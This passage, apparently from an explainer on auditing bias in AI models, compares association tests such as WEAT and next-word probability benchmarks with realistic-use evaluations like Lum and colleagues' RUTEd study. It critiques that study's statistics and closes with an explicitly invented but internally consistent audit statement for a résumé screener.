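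The IAT correlations don't apply to models, because they relate differences between people's scores to differences in their behaviour. Neither 0.236 nor 0.148 measures how often a model with a given effect size will discriminate. However, the mixed results of lowering WEAT effect sizes parallel the finding of Forscher and colleagues.

Auditors of models can also change the name on a résumé, rerun the system and compare the decisions, thousands of times if necessary. Psychologists can rarely watch the same manager judge the same applicant under two names, so auditors have less excuse than psychologists for relying on an indirect measure.

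### Testing a realistic use

Testing a model's behavior isn't enough if the task is artificial. Lum and colleagues argue that many bias benchmarks are "trick tests", which elicit an association in a situation that no user would create. They propose evaluations based on Realistic Use and Tangible Effects (RUTEd).

For a standard test, the researchers gave language models phrases such as "accountant is" and measured the probability that the next word would be male or female. They used 40 occupations, half with mostly male workers and half with mostly female ones. They then asked the models for three kinds of longer text about the same occupations: a bedtime story about a child who grows up to do the job, a short profile of an imaginary user of a product, and a paragraph for somebody learning English. They generated at least 30 texts per occupation and task, and counted pronouns to see whether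 each text was about a man or a woman.

Each task gets three scores:

- *Neutrality* is the average distance from an equal split between men and women, whichever way the split leans.
- *Skew* is the average share of men minus the average share of women.
- *Stereotype* is the share of texts that match the majority in the occupation minus the share that go against it.

If a model followed the gender stereotype for every job, making every nurse a woman and every carpenter a man, neutrality and stereotype would both be 1 and skew would be 0. If it made everybody a man, neutrality and skew would both be 1 and stereotype would be 0. "Bias" can therefore refer to quite different behaviour even within one task.

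The table shows the rank correlations between the standard test and each realistic task.

| Task | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| User profiles | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| English exercises | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

The average is 0.12. The realistic tasks didn't predict one another either, with average correlations from 0.04 to 0.18. Lum and colleagues conclude that a developer who used the standard test to pick the least biased model would do no better than chance.

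The evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests. The study tested nine models but could run the standard test on only seven, because the test needs word probabilities and these weren't available for the other two. With seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be significant, so the study could miss even a fairly strong relationship. The standard test's choice of least biased model matched none of the nine realistic results, but random guessing would also miss all nine about a quarter of the time. The study also counts the most negative skew as the least biased, so a model that wrote almost entirely about women would rank as less biased than a balanced one.

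Their advice doesn't depend on the correlation being zero. A developer would need good evidence that a short test predicts behaviour in the intended use, and seven models with correlations from −0.39 to 0.57 don't provide it. The standard test here measures word probabilities, while a WEAT measures cosines, which are even further from the text that users read.

The three tasks aren't a ready-made replacement, since Lum and colleagues say they haven't validated them for practical decisions. They say a teacher worried about gender in English exercises should test the exact exercises the class will use. The study also covers realistic use better than tangible effects, since nobody read the stories to children and measured what the children came to believe about jobs. For a hiring tool, the equivalent would be to record who gets an interview after recruiters see the tool's recommendations, because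 recruiters may correct its bias, ignore its advice or add their own bias.

### A model audit statement

The following statement describes an audit of a résumé screener built on an embedding model. Its figures are invented but consistent with one another. It presents the evidence about word associations separately from the evidence about the screener's decisions.

> The auditors compared 16 men's and 16 women's names with 16 career and 16 family words. They matched the lists on word frequency and fixed them before computing any cosines. Men's names had mean cosines of 0.210 with career words and 0.190 with family words; the means for women's names were 0.180 and 0.190. The raw difference was 0.030 (95% interval across names, 0.008 to 0.052). The WEAT effect size was 0.90, using the sample standard deviation of all 32 association scores, with a two-sided permutation p-value of 0.009. Of 1,000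 control tests on neutral words of similar frequency, 14 produced effect sizes at least as far from zero. The auditors then ran 2,000 accounting résumés through the screener twice, once with a man's name and once with a woman's, and advanced the top 20% of all 4,000 versions. Of these, 412 had men's names (20.6% of the men's versions) and 388 had women's names (19.4% of the women's versions), a ratio of 0.94 and a gap of 1.2 percentage points (95% interval across résumés, 0.2 to 2.2). Sixty-two résumés advanced only with a man's name and 38 only with a woman's. These results support the claim that a woman's name slightly lowers an applicant's chance of being advanced by the screener, for résumés like these and at this cut-off. The audit did not test whether the association with career words causes the gap, or whether recruiters' final decisions differ.
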